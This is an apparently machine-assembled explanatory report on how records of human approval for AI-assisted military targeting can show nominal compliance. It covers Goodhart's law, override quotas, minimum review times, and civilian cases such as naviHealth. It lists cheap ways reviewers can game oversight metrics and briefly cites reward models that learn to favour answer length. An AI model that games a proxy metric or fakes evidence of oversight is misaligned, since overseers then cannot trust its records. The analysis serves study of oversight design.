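# Nominal compliance and the gaming of metrics for human control over lethal force

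## What rules on human control ask for and what the records show

Human control over lethal force is the principle that a person, not a machine, decides when a weapon kills. It has become a matter for law and diplomacy because armed forces now use artificial intelligence to find and rank targets, and some weapons can attack without a further order. The strict version, called *meaningful human control*, requires that a person with enough information, time and authority actually decide on the use of force. States dispute that wording and most of the other wording in this field.

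In practice, much of the checking on whether people follow such rules relies on records. In a *sign-off*, an officer presses a button and the system stores a name, a time and perhaps a typed reason. A month of sign-offs can be used to calculate figures such as the *override* rate, the share of recommendations that officers rejected or changed. *Nominal compliance* occurs when the record is complete but the officer did not exercise the judgment it is meant to document. It need not involve dishonesty. An exhausted officer who approves the two-hundredth target of a shift without studying the file leaves much the same log entry as a colleague who studied it.

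### Loops, weapons and recommendations

A *human in the loop* has to approve an action before it happens. A *human on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself, and can stop it, so the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, an *autonomous weapon* is one that can pick its own targets and attack them after activation, with no more input from an operator. The person who switches it on may not know which target it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). A remotely piloted drone can be quite different, since its operator may make every decision about targets.

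Most of the difficulty with records comes from *decision support systems*, which find, rank or recommend targets and leave the formal decision to a person. On paper, only that person's approval distinguishes such a system from an autonomous weapon. If the person approves without thinking, the system behaves like an autonomous weapon with a short delay. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which merges sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Even specialists find the categories hard to keep straight. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous systems.

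The US military may also be moving from keeping humans in the loop to keeping them on the loop. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a revised doctrine on how US forces pick targets. Bloomberg reviewed the document. Its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a planned shift from systems "in which a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human "is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", without specifying which decisions are critical.

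### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires that weapons with autonomous functions be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association noted in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

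The vagueness is deliberate. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute commentary on the American position, illustrates the reasoning with a defensive system that shoots down drones, which may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition circling over a city in search of a target. This seems right, and requiring the same number of seconds of human input for both would make little sense. But the vagueness also makes compliance hard to check, because no log entry can show that the level of human judgment was too low if nobody has written down what level a given weapon requires in a given mission.

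In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update the directive, with a review every year after that. The update has to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not use the words "human judgment", but it defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor "the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action. A human on the loop could meet that standard, and arguably so could one who corrects the system after its first wrong strike.

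The 90 days ended on 3 September. In late September, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), a summary of a Washington Post report, still described the new text as unreleased. No public copy had appeared by December, but this is weak evidence that no new text exists, because the change to targeting doctrine in April was made without an announcement. This report therefore uses the 2023 version.

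### Three months in Geneva

Since 2017, a group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

At the group's session in March 2026, more than 70 states backed a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", to apply from a weapon's design through to its use. The American delegation rejected the term "human control". According to the Lieber Institute commentary, it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argued that the existing law of armed conflict already requires human judgment when a commander distinguishes civilians from combatants, weighs civilian harm against military advantage and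 takes precautions. It also argued that a fixed standard would hamper forces whose enemies accept no such limit, and that people remain accountable whatever the machine does. Compliance with the American wording would be harder to audit, because good faith is a state of mind and logs are poor evidence of it.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, their chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. IANS, again relaying The Washington Post, reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, along with language on explainability and traceability. Of all the provisions under discussion, these dealt most directly with what a reviewer does and what record that leaves. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked during the session for the word "human"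 to be attached to both "judgment" and "control" in the text. Türkiye, by contrast, stated in another United Nations transcript that neither term creates a new legal standard or requires constant direct control.

The Seventh Review Conference then met for five days and closed in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. It did not give them a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity and pointed to 163 states that had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month before, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United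 States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. No treaty specific to these weapons is therefore in force, but the general law of armed conflict still applies to them.

Even a treaty might not cover decision support systems. The draft definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) applies to a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve does not obviously fit that definition.

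### The Senate bills

Bills in Congress go into more detail. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) compares the six military AI bills that senators introduced in May and June 2026. Adam Schiff's bill would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review. Mark Kelly's would require the department to keep records relating to targeting decisions. Elissa Slotkin's would ban lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, but would allow a waiver for systems that make no more errors than a trained operator. Kelly and Tom Cotton proposed a study of how AI affects its users' skills.

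The most influential bill came from Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Senate Armed Services Committee used much of its language in the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which was finished on 10 June. The draft also includes the Slotkin prohibition, without the waiver. The House version is looser, though one section would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, which would cover decision support. When Just Security's article appeared, both chambers still had to vote and then negotiate a joint text, which usually comes to a vote in December or January. The final act may drop or reword any of the clauses described here, which come from the summer drafts.

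The Senate draft is based on "ultimate human responsibility", which means that a commander or operator can "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" a use of force, ensure that it is lawful and understand its context. These are all abilities, and an officer who approves 3,000 targets in a row without questioning any of them has still had the ability to intervene each time. One clause does concern the exercise of judgment. It requires the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", but it repeats the old phrase from the directive and still sets no threshold.

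As Just Security pointed out, none of the bills settles how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs, or at which stage of targeting human judgment matters most. They set no minimum review time, which is understandable because any figure would be wrong for some weapon. But reporting from Gaza and the size of the Iran campaign suggest that review time is the first thing cut when machines supply the targets.

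### One target and its log

An invented case can help show how much of a reviewer's work an investigator could reconstruct later. In it, software nominates a warehouse as a rocket store, and US forces strike it the same morning. The steps below are schematic because the newest public edition of American targeting doctrine dates from 2018. The middle column is a guess at what a system could store if its builders followed the Senate committee's text, which calls for records of "target selection data and logic".

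| Step | What the log can hold | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor feeds arrive and software merges them | Source and time of each image or signal | The hours when nobody was watching the warehouse |
| Software nominates the warehouse | Model version, score, rank, the data behind the score | How far to trust the score for this kind of building, in this weather |
| An analyst validates it | Name, time of opening the file, time of the click | Whether the analyst studied the images or only the score |
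| Staff estimate civilian harm and a lawyer reviews | The estimate, the form, the signatures | Doubts that someone voiced aloud and nobody typed |
| The commander approves | Name, time, legal authority, a typed rationale | What the commander had understood, and whether a refusal was a realistic option |
| Aircraft strike | Weapon, coordinates, time, video | Whether anyone looked again between approval and release |
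| Staff assess the result | Damage to the building | Casualties out of the camera's view, and any link back to the quality of the review |

The middle column mostly covers machines and events, and most of the gaps in the right column concern people. Some of those gaps would be easy to close. A system could record how many other files were waiting when the commander approved one, or which images the analyst enlarged. The Senate drafts do little to encourage such records. Just Security found that few of the bills require any monitoring of overreliance on the machine, and that most concentrate on technical failures.

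The second row shows why this matters, because the log entry may be the same whether an analyst looks at the pictures or trusts the system's score. In early tests the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. In those conditions, a review by an analyst who knows this and looks at the pictures adds far more than approval by one who trusts the score. Storing more data would not reveal what either analyst would have concluded without seeing the score.

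### Control, evidence, metric, target

Arguments about oversight often confuse four things. The first, *control*, is a fact about the decision itself, namely that the commander would probably have noticed if the case for striking the warehouse had been bad, and could have stopped the strike. The second, *evidence of control*, is anything that makes an outsider think control more or less likely. The click is weak evidence because it appears in both careful and empty reviews. A written query about a lorry in the third photograph is much stronger evidence.

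A *metric* is a number computed from such evidence over many decisions, such as the median review time or the override rate. If a file takes a minute to read and the median review lasts four seconds, headquarters can tell that at least half the reviews were too short for anyone to read the file. A metric becomes a *target*, in the management sense, once somebody has to reach it. If headquarters tells the same unit to show a median of sixty seconds, reviewers can raise the figure by reading with more care or by leaving each file open while they do something else.

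A rule can also put pressure on the figures without setting a numerical target. On 28 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that requires a signed explanation for any rejected request. The memo covers counter-drone equipment, which is some way from strikes on people. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* listed no matching requirement for approvals. If refusing a request takes a page of writing and approving it takes a click, a low override rate might mean that the requests were good, or only that people dislike the extra writing.

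### Four forms of nominal compliance

*Checkbox approval*, or rubber-stamping, is approval without examination. An officer with forty nominations in the queue sees a high score beside each one and approves them all without opening a file. This is the easiest of the four forms to spot, because anyone who reads the timestamps can see that forty approvals took two minutes.

A diligent officer can still give an *uninformed sign-off*. Suppose the officer spends ten minutes reading every field on the screen and finds nothing wrong with the warehouse as a target. The newest photograph is six weeks old and a family has moved in since, but the screen does not display the photograph's age. The review time and rationale both look excellent on record, and a longer minimum review would not have helped.

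The *filled quota* appears when a superior who worries about rubber-stamping requires every reviewer to reject five per cent of recommendations. A reviewer can approve ninety-five files and reject the next five without reading any of them, and the override rate will still be the five per cent the superior required.

The last case is the *record written afterwards*. A commander approves a strike with a nod in a crowded operations room. That evening, or after a journalist calls about the deaths, a staff officer fills in the rationale field with the usual sentence about military advantage. The sentence may be true, but it was nobody's reason at the time. Unless the system records when each field was filled in, an investigator can't distinguish it from a reason written before the strike.

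## Why a measure of human control weakens once it is required

An officer who must reject five files in every hundred might reject the last five unread. Scholars in several fields have described this kind of response to a target. Their claims now mostly go under the name *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The original claims were narrower, and they lead to different predictions about an override rate.

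### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1970 the Bank of England published estimates, by its adviser Charles Goodhart, of how much money the British would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, so the Bank argued that it could drop its direct limits on lending and control the money supply through interest rates alone. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's main gauge. Goodhart's memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) attributes much of this to the new regime. Banks that were free to compete offered such high interest on deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. The relationship still held for narrow money, which was not the Bank's main gauge. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the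 central bank's preferred indicator.

He turned the observation into what he called a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Sydney. In its usual wording, any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The version in the memoir omits "tend to". The law is about correlations. Suppose an army finds that units with high override rates make fewer bad strikes. Once headquarters uses override rates to manage units, this correlation may well fail even if every officer is honest, because doing so changes why overrides happen. A figure that headquarters doesn't use for control might stay informative for longer.

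*Goodhart's law* (2018), an entry written in the first person as Goodhart and reposted on a central-banking blog, adds that authorities often want to show they have met the targets they set, and may tolerate manipulation to do so. Most retellings of the law omit this point. A ministry that has promised parliament a five per cent override rate, for example, has little reason to ask how its officers reach it.

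The psychologist Donald Campbell made a stronger claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more officials use a quantitative indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and that it will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example was school tests, which measure achievement reasonably well under normal teaching but lose that value and distort the teaching once scores become its goal. The best-known military case is the body counts of the Vietnam War. A rejection quota distorts an officer's decisions when the officer rejects sound recommendations to meet it, or approves a doubtful one because the week's quota is already met.

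Campbell still wanted to use numbers. He praised psychologists for recognising degrees of validity "between total worthlessness and utter perfection" and for using measures they knew to be partly biased. It seems right to treat an override rate the same way.

The sentence most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in 1997 about British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which does little to distinguish students once universities expect most of them to get one. Similarly, if every unit reports an override rate of five per cent, the figure no longer distinguishes careful units from careless ones, even if some reached it honestly.

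### Four ways for review time to mislead

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms of Goodhart's law into four types, which often occur together. In each, optimizing for a proxy breaks down its statistical relationship to the real goal. For human control over lethal force, the proxy can be review time, the interval between opening a target file and approving it, and the goal is scrutiny.

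The *regressional* variant needs only noise. Manheim and Garrabrant write the proxy as the goal plus a random error, M = G + ξ. Review time includes scrutiny, but also phone calls and slow connections. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_G² and σ_ξ², an officer whose review time is above average by some amount is above average in scrutiny by only a fraction of it:

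σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ξ²)

If scrutiny and noise have equal variance, an extra sixty seconds on the clock suggests thirty extra seconds of scrutiny. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting a basketball team on height alone. It treats this regressional form of Goodhart's law as the easiest to handle, because anyone who knows how noisy the proxy is can correct for the noise with Bayes' rule.

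That correction works only if very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analysed the same equation and found only a very weak effect when errors are normally distributed. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Errors in review times could plausibly follow this pattern. An officer who leaves a file open over lunch logs an hour of review, longer than anyone would spend examining one photograph of a warehouse. A headquarters that commended its longest reviews might mostly be commending officers who had left files open while they were away.

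*Extremal* failure happens when pressure moves the proxy outside the range in which anyone had observed its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than its designers planned for. Among reviews lasting between ten seconds and three minutes, longer ones may well catch more errors. If headquarters then pushes the average to fifteen minutes, the queue grows, the photographs in it age and the officers tire. The old data contain no fifteen-minute reviews, so they don't show these effects.

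The *causal* variant arises when the regulator changes the measure without changing what used to produce it. Officers who have doubts read more slowly and catch more mistakes, so slower reviews tend to be better. If the software greys out the approve button for a minute, every review becomes slow without making officers any more doubtful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in training AI systems. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers run longer, a scoring model may learn to favour length, and selecting by its scores then yields longer answers of no higher quality.

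In the *adversarial* variant, people with goals of their own respond to the metric. A reviewer who needs a sixty-second average can open forty files at once and let their clocks run together. A contractor who knows that the army buys whichever system shows the longest reviews has no reason to fix slow software. This kind of gaming happened in English hospitals, where the government wanted emergency departments to see patients within four hours of admission. According to ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found that managers kept patients waiting in ambulances until they were sure of meeting the limit. They also drafted in extra staff for the measurement period and turned trolleys into "beds" by placing them in hallways. Like the reviewer who opens files early, the managers who held patients in ambulances changed when the clock started.

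For review time, the causal and adversarial variants seem the most serious. Statistics can deal with ordinary noise, and a modest target avoids the extremes. But once reviewers are waiting out a timer, collecting more timestamps would not show how much any of them read.

### Ten minutes, two tasks

A reward for good records can reduce scrutiny even without noise or cheating, because time is limited. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the general case in 1991, in what economists call the multitask model. An employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time or attention, a stronger reward for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. The employer may then do better with weak incentives, or a flat salary, than with a bonus for the measurable tasks.

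A small version fits the reviewer. Suppose that each file comes with T minutes, which the reviewer splits between scrutiny s and documentation d. The reviewer maximises

v√s + b√d, subject to s + d = T

where v is the weight that the reviewer puts on scrutiny and b is the reward for documentation, such as a good inspection report or protection from blame. The square roots mean that each extra minute on a task adds less than the one before. Substituting d = T − s and setting the derivative to zero gives

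v / (2√s) = b / (2√(T − s))

Cross-multiplying and squaring turns this into v²(T − s) = b²s, and therefore

s = T·v² / (v² + b²)

With T = 10 and v = 1, scrutiny takes all 10 minutes at b = 0. It falls to 5 minutes at b = 1 and to 2 at b = 2, with the other 8 spent on paperwork. The reviewer works the full ten minutes in every case. Because b is squared, doubling it quadruples the ratio of writing to reading. Allowing twenty minutes per file at b = 2 would raise scrutiny to only 4 minutes.

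The model also reproduces Goodhart's experience with money. At b = 1, reviewers with six minutes per file spend three reading and three writing, and reviewers with fourteen minutes spend seven on each. A researcher who watched them would find that each extra minute of writing goes with an extra minute of scrutiny. Suppose headquarters learns of this and raises b to 2, hoping for more scrutiny. The six-minute reviewers now write for 4.8 minutes and read for 1.2, while the others write for 11.2 and read for 2.8. Anyone who still assumed a minute of scrutiny for each minute of writing would overestimate scrutiny by a factor of four.

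The result can reverse if writing the record makes the reviewer think. If each minute of documentation is worth k minutes of scrutiny, and the reviewer divides time as before, effective scrutiny is s + kd. With b = 2 and k = 0.5, this is 6 minutes, still less than the 10 the reviewer gave when paperwork was not rewarded. It exceeds 10 only if k is greater than 1, meaning that a minute of writing adds more to scrutiny than a minute of reading.

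This condition is demanding, but a well-chosen question might meet it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion helped people work better with the algorithm. A box that accepts the usual sentence about military advantage probably has a k close to zero. Even a good question may lose its effect once officers learn which answer is accepted.

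The effect reverses more easily when the reviewer was not using the time anyway. If each minute of writing counts as half a minute of scrutiny, someone who used to click after one minute and now has to write for nine more does 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 minutes of effective scrutiny. Documentation rules therefore probably help most where review was already nominal and do the most harm where officers were reading carefully.

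### Procedures for outsiders

An army could understand all of this and still reward the record, because outsiders can see the record and mostly can't see the scrutiny. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal procedures because governments, professions and the public expect them, whether or not they improve the work. Following such a procedure to the letter may slow the work, but an organisation that dropped it would lose its legitimacy. Organisations avoid this choice by *decoupling* the procedure from the daily work. They continue both with few connections between them, and managers take care not to look too closely at how far the two differ.

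Suppose an air campaign produces 300 nominations a day and its allies insist on human approval, so it sets up an approval cell with trained officers, a checklist and a lawyer on call. If the people who tune the software never hear of the cell's doubts, and a refused file goes to the next shift, the cell satisfies the allies but has little effect on what the aircraft hit. This can happen without anyone planning it or lying about it. Lowering the reward for paperwork, which helps in the multitask model, would not help much here, because even an officer who spends all ten minutes on scrutiny has little influence on the outcome.

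Audits may not solve this problem. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) argues that auditors can rarely check the work of a large organisation directly, so they check its internal controls, and the organisation learns to build controls that are easy to audit. The audit can then become a ritual that reassures people without examining the work. Strathern's *The Tyranny of Transparency* (2000) makes a similar complaint about British universities. Officially the audits tested academics' performance, but "everyone knows", she wrote, that they tested how amenable academics were to auditing. An inspector of the approval cell could likewise confirm that the checklist exists, that every officer has a training certificate and that every approval has a signature, without opening a target file.

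In *The Limits of the Numerical*, Newfield (2015) called Power's suggestion that governance by metrics would soon run its course the only false note in Power's book. The record-keeping clauses in the 2026 Senate bills suggest that Newfield was right to reject it.

### The nearest human

A sign-off also identifies someone to blame when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for that person's position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the technology and whoever chose it.

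Green describes a case in Detroit in which police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system immediately blamed the investigators. The police chief later said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but the chief, not the investigators, had chosen to use a tool with that error rate.

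Officers can anticipate this. In the small model, fear of blame raises b, because a full rationale is an approving officer's best protection. Writing it takes time away from the reading that might prevent a bad strike.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms.

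Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Any nominal human involvement technically satisfies such a rule, so the rule may even encourage rubber-stamping. Another fourteen stress the official's discretion to disagree with the algorithm, but Green objects that people use this discretion badly. Police in London, for example, judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain defendants whom the tool would have released. The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" human input without defining it. They suggest that the reviewer should be able to override the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that most overrides make decisions worse, that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations,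 and that people still defer to machines despite training and explicit instructions to check. He also notes that "meaningful human control" over weapons is imprecise in the same way.

His second objection builds on this one. If reviewers cannot catch the errors, requiring a reviewer leaves the errors in place but answers the public's objection to the system, so a flawed tool that might have been repaired or banned goes into service. Officials and vendors gain a false sense of security and someone to blame. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence is useless,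 and if it is allowed to change sentences, its accuracy matters and the judge's discretion is no substitute.

The same reasoning applies to override rates. Under European and British data protection guidance, decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Green thinks this is the wrong remedy, because an algorithm that is safe only with frequent overrides needs to be fixed or withdrawn. If a targeting cell rejects a third of its nominations, it may be exercising independent judgment, but it is equally possible that the software is poor and that the cell misses many of the software's other mistakes.

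Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that people can actually oversee the system, and then win approval from the public or an elected body. Armed forces could adopt the evidence requirement by testing officers on a system before fielding it. Public approval is harder to apply to targeting, where even the revised American doctrine remains unpublished.

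### What the rules still provide

The strength of the argument about legitimacy depends on what would happen without the rule. If a police department could not point to human oversight, it might have to give up facial recognition, as several American jurisdictions have done. An army at war seems more likely to use its targeting software anyway, with less review. In that case the rule adds little to the software's legitimacy, and the rule's modest benefits matter more. The argument is stronger in diplomacy, where a government that promises human approval of every strike may find it easier to resist a treaty.

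One of those benefits is that a rule makes oversight somebody's duty. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity that "does not arise incidentally", so an organisation has to designate overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Without a rule, neither the analyst who skips the photographs nor the superior who allowed four seconds per file has breached anything.

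The rule also produces a record. This record can still reveal a burst of unread approvals after the unit's average review time has become useless for comparing it with other units. Gaming weakens this evidence but seldom makes it worthless, because reviewers who wait out a timer still leave traces, such as images they never enlarged.

The most important reply is that the rule puts a person in a position to refuse, and such people sometimes catch the machine's mistakes. Green himself cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many errors made by a tool that scores families for risk, though he also cites evidence that algorithmic errors worsen experts' judgment. He does not want algorithms to run without human oversight. Gaube and colleagues say that refusal requires enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control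 to do something about it. An overseer who has responsibility without that control creates only an illusion of human control. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An override rate gives little information about that, which is one reason for interest in planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

Paperwork can also discourage refusal. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override, a practice that Green thinks researchers should evaluate. The requirement might prevent bad overrides, which he says are common, but like Hegseth's counter-drone memo it makes agreeing easier than refusing. In child welfare, a wrong decision in either direction can hurt a child, so it isn't obvious which choice should require more writing. With a strike, a mistaken refusal usually means a delay or a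 lost target, though it sometimes gets one's own soldiers killed, while a mistaken approval can kill a family. If only one of the two decisions requires written reasons, it should probably be the approval.

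## Override quotas and minimum review times, worked through in numbers

Requiring a written reason for every approval would make every review longer. A headquarters that finds this too slow can instead set rules for two figures its software already collects, the override rate and the review time. It can set an *override quota*, which reviewers must reach or may not exceed, or a *minimum review time*, which must pass before an action can go ahead. Both rules are easy to write, and simple arithmetic is enough to find most of their weaknesses.

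### A thousand nominations

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects exactly those 100. A careless reviewer rejects 100 files at random. Since one file in ten is wrong, the careless reviewer's rejections will include about 10 errors (usually between 4 and 16) and about 90 sound targets. The other 90 or so errors go through to a strike. Both reviewers have an override rate of 10 per cent, as do the other two in this table.

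| Reviewer | Errors rejected | Sound targets rejected | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly good | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Random | about 10 | about 90 | about 90 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The rate can't separate them because it mixes good rejections with bad ones. Let e be the share of nominations that are wrong, h the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of sound nominations that the reviewer rejects. The override rate is then

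r = e·h + (1 − e)·f

With r and e both at 0.1, this gives f = (1 − h)/9. Every value of h from 0 to 1 gives a valid f, so a 10 per cent override rate is compatible with catching all of the errors or none of them.

The override rate is still useful if headquarters has an independent estimate of the software's errors, for example from investigating a random sample of nominations. If the software makes 100 errors and the reviewers reject only 10 files, they must have approved at least 90 of the errors. In general, with E errors and R rejections, there are at least E − R wrongful approvals when E is larger, and at least R − E wrongful rejections when R is larger. Headquarters can therefore sometimes use the override rate to show that a review went badly, but never to show that it went well.

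A quota causes trouble as soon as the software changes. Suppose an update cuts the errors from 100 to 20. Under a 10 per cent quota, the perfect reviewer still has to reject 100 files, 80 of which are sound. If the developers treat rejections as known mistakes and retrain the software on them, four in five of this reviewer's corrections will be wrong.

A quota that caps rejections causes harm when the software gets worse. If errors rise to 200, a reviewer who may reject no more than 100 files has to approve at least 100 wrong targets. Changes on this scale are plausible when an army moves a system to a new theatre. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the image recognition in the Pentagon's Maven system had been trained mainly on data from Afghanistan and was of little use in Ukraine until satellite images of that country were added.

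### Cheap ways to reach ten per cent

Reviewers who have to fill a quota have several options that take less effort than reading:

- They can reject the nominations with the lowest scores. This may catch more errors than chance would, but only because the software had already marked those files as doubtful. Raising the score threshold would do the same job without a reviewer.
- They can reject a target at ten o'clock and approve it when the software nominates it again at eleven. The log gains a rejection and the aircraft hit the target anyway.
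- They can choose targets that nobody could have struck that day, because of cloud or because another unit has already destroyed them.
- Where any change counts as an override, they can move the aim point by two metres.
- They can ask the people upstream to add obvious duds. If 111 empty fields join 1,000 real nominations and the reviewers reject only the fields, the rate comes to 10 per cent and every real nomination goes through.

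An auditor with the full log could fairly easily find the renominated targets and the tiny changes in aim point. Rejecting the lowest-scoring files is harder to object to, because a careful reviewer would reject many of the same ones.

### Prisons, nursing homes and job centres

Civilian institutions have managed staff by such figures for years. American prison systems score inmates to decide how secure a unit each needs, and staff can overrule the score under policies such as the Montana Department of Corrections' *Offender Classification System*. By a common rule of thumb in the field, override rates of roughly 5 to 15 per cent are healthy, because staff who hardly ever override may be following the score blindly, while very frequent overrides suggest a problem with the score or with how staff use it.

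A band gives reviewers more room than a fixed quota, but it can still force wrong decisions. If 20 of 1,000 files are wrong, a reviewer who must reject at least 5 per cent has to reject at least 30 sound ones. If 200 are wrong, a reviewer who may reject no more than 15 per cent has to approve at least 50 of them. It makes more sense to use the band as an alarm, so that a rate outside it prompts someone to look at the cases.

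New Mexico would have set off that alarm. The UNM Institute for Social Research's *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* gives figures for February 2024 that add up to 2,057 inmates who scored at Level I, the lowest security level, but the department placed only 194 inmates there. Even if all 194 had scored at Level I, staff must have overridden at least 1,863 of the 4,087 scores, or 46 per cent. That is far too many for a scoring system meant to guide placements. The totals do not show whether the scores are too lenient or whether the staff, or the policies they must apply, are too cautious.

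naviHealth, a contractor owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, pressed its case managers to agree with an algorithm that predicts how long an older patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Case managers run the algorithm and recommend whether to extend a stay or stop paying for it, and one of the company's physicians makes the final decision. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents showing that the company's target for case managers in 2022 was to keep their patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 the company cut this to less than 1 per cent.

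The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay for 101. If one of them caught pneumonia and needed ten more days, the case manager would have to cut a total of nine days from the other nine patients' stays.

A total like this is even less informative than a count of overrides, because a patient who stays five days too long and another who leaves five days too early cancel out. The 2023 target also counted "short stays", including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. On a simple reading of the formula, a patient with a predicted stay of 15 days who returned to hospital after 3 would have put the case manager 12 days ahead.

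The company and its former staff disagree about how strictly it enforced the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told Ross and Herman that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for filing paperwork late and missing her performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not give employees incentives to use the tool to deny care. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the target was one of several metrics and did not apply to the care of individual patients. The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence about punishment comes mainly from three former employees. Even by the company's account, though, supervisors looked more closely at case managers who missed the target, and the company mentioned no similar check on those who met it. A case manager who wanted to avoid questions therefore had a reason to agree with the algorithm.

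Poland set no such target, and its clerks still almost never changed the computer's results. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. The group with the worst prospects received very little. It made up 33 per cent of the unemployed, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. Clerks could change a result, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest they did so in just under 1 case in 100. If the system put 5 people in every 100 into the wrong group, the clerks left at least four of those five there.

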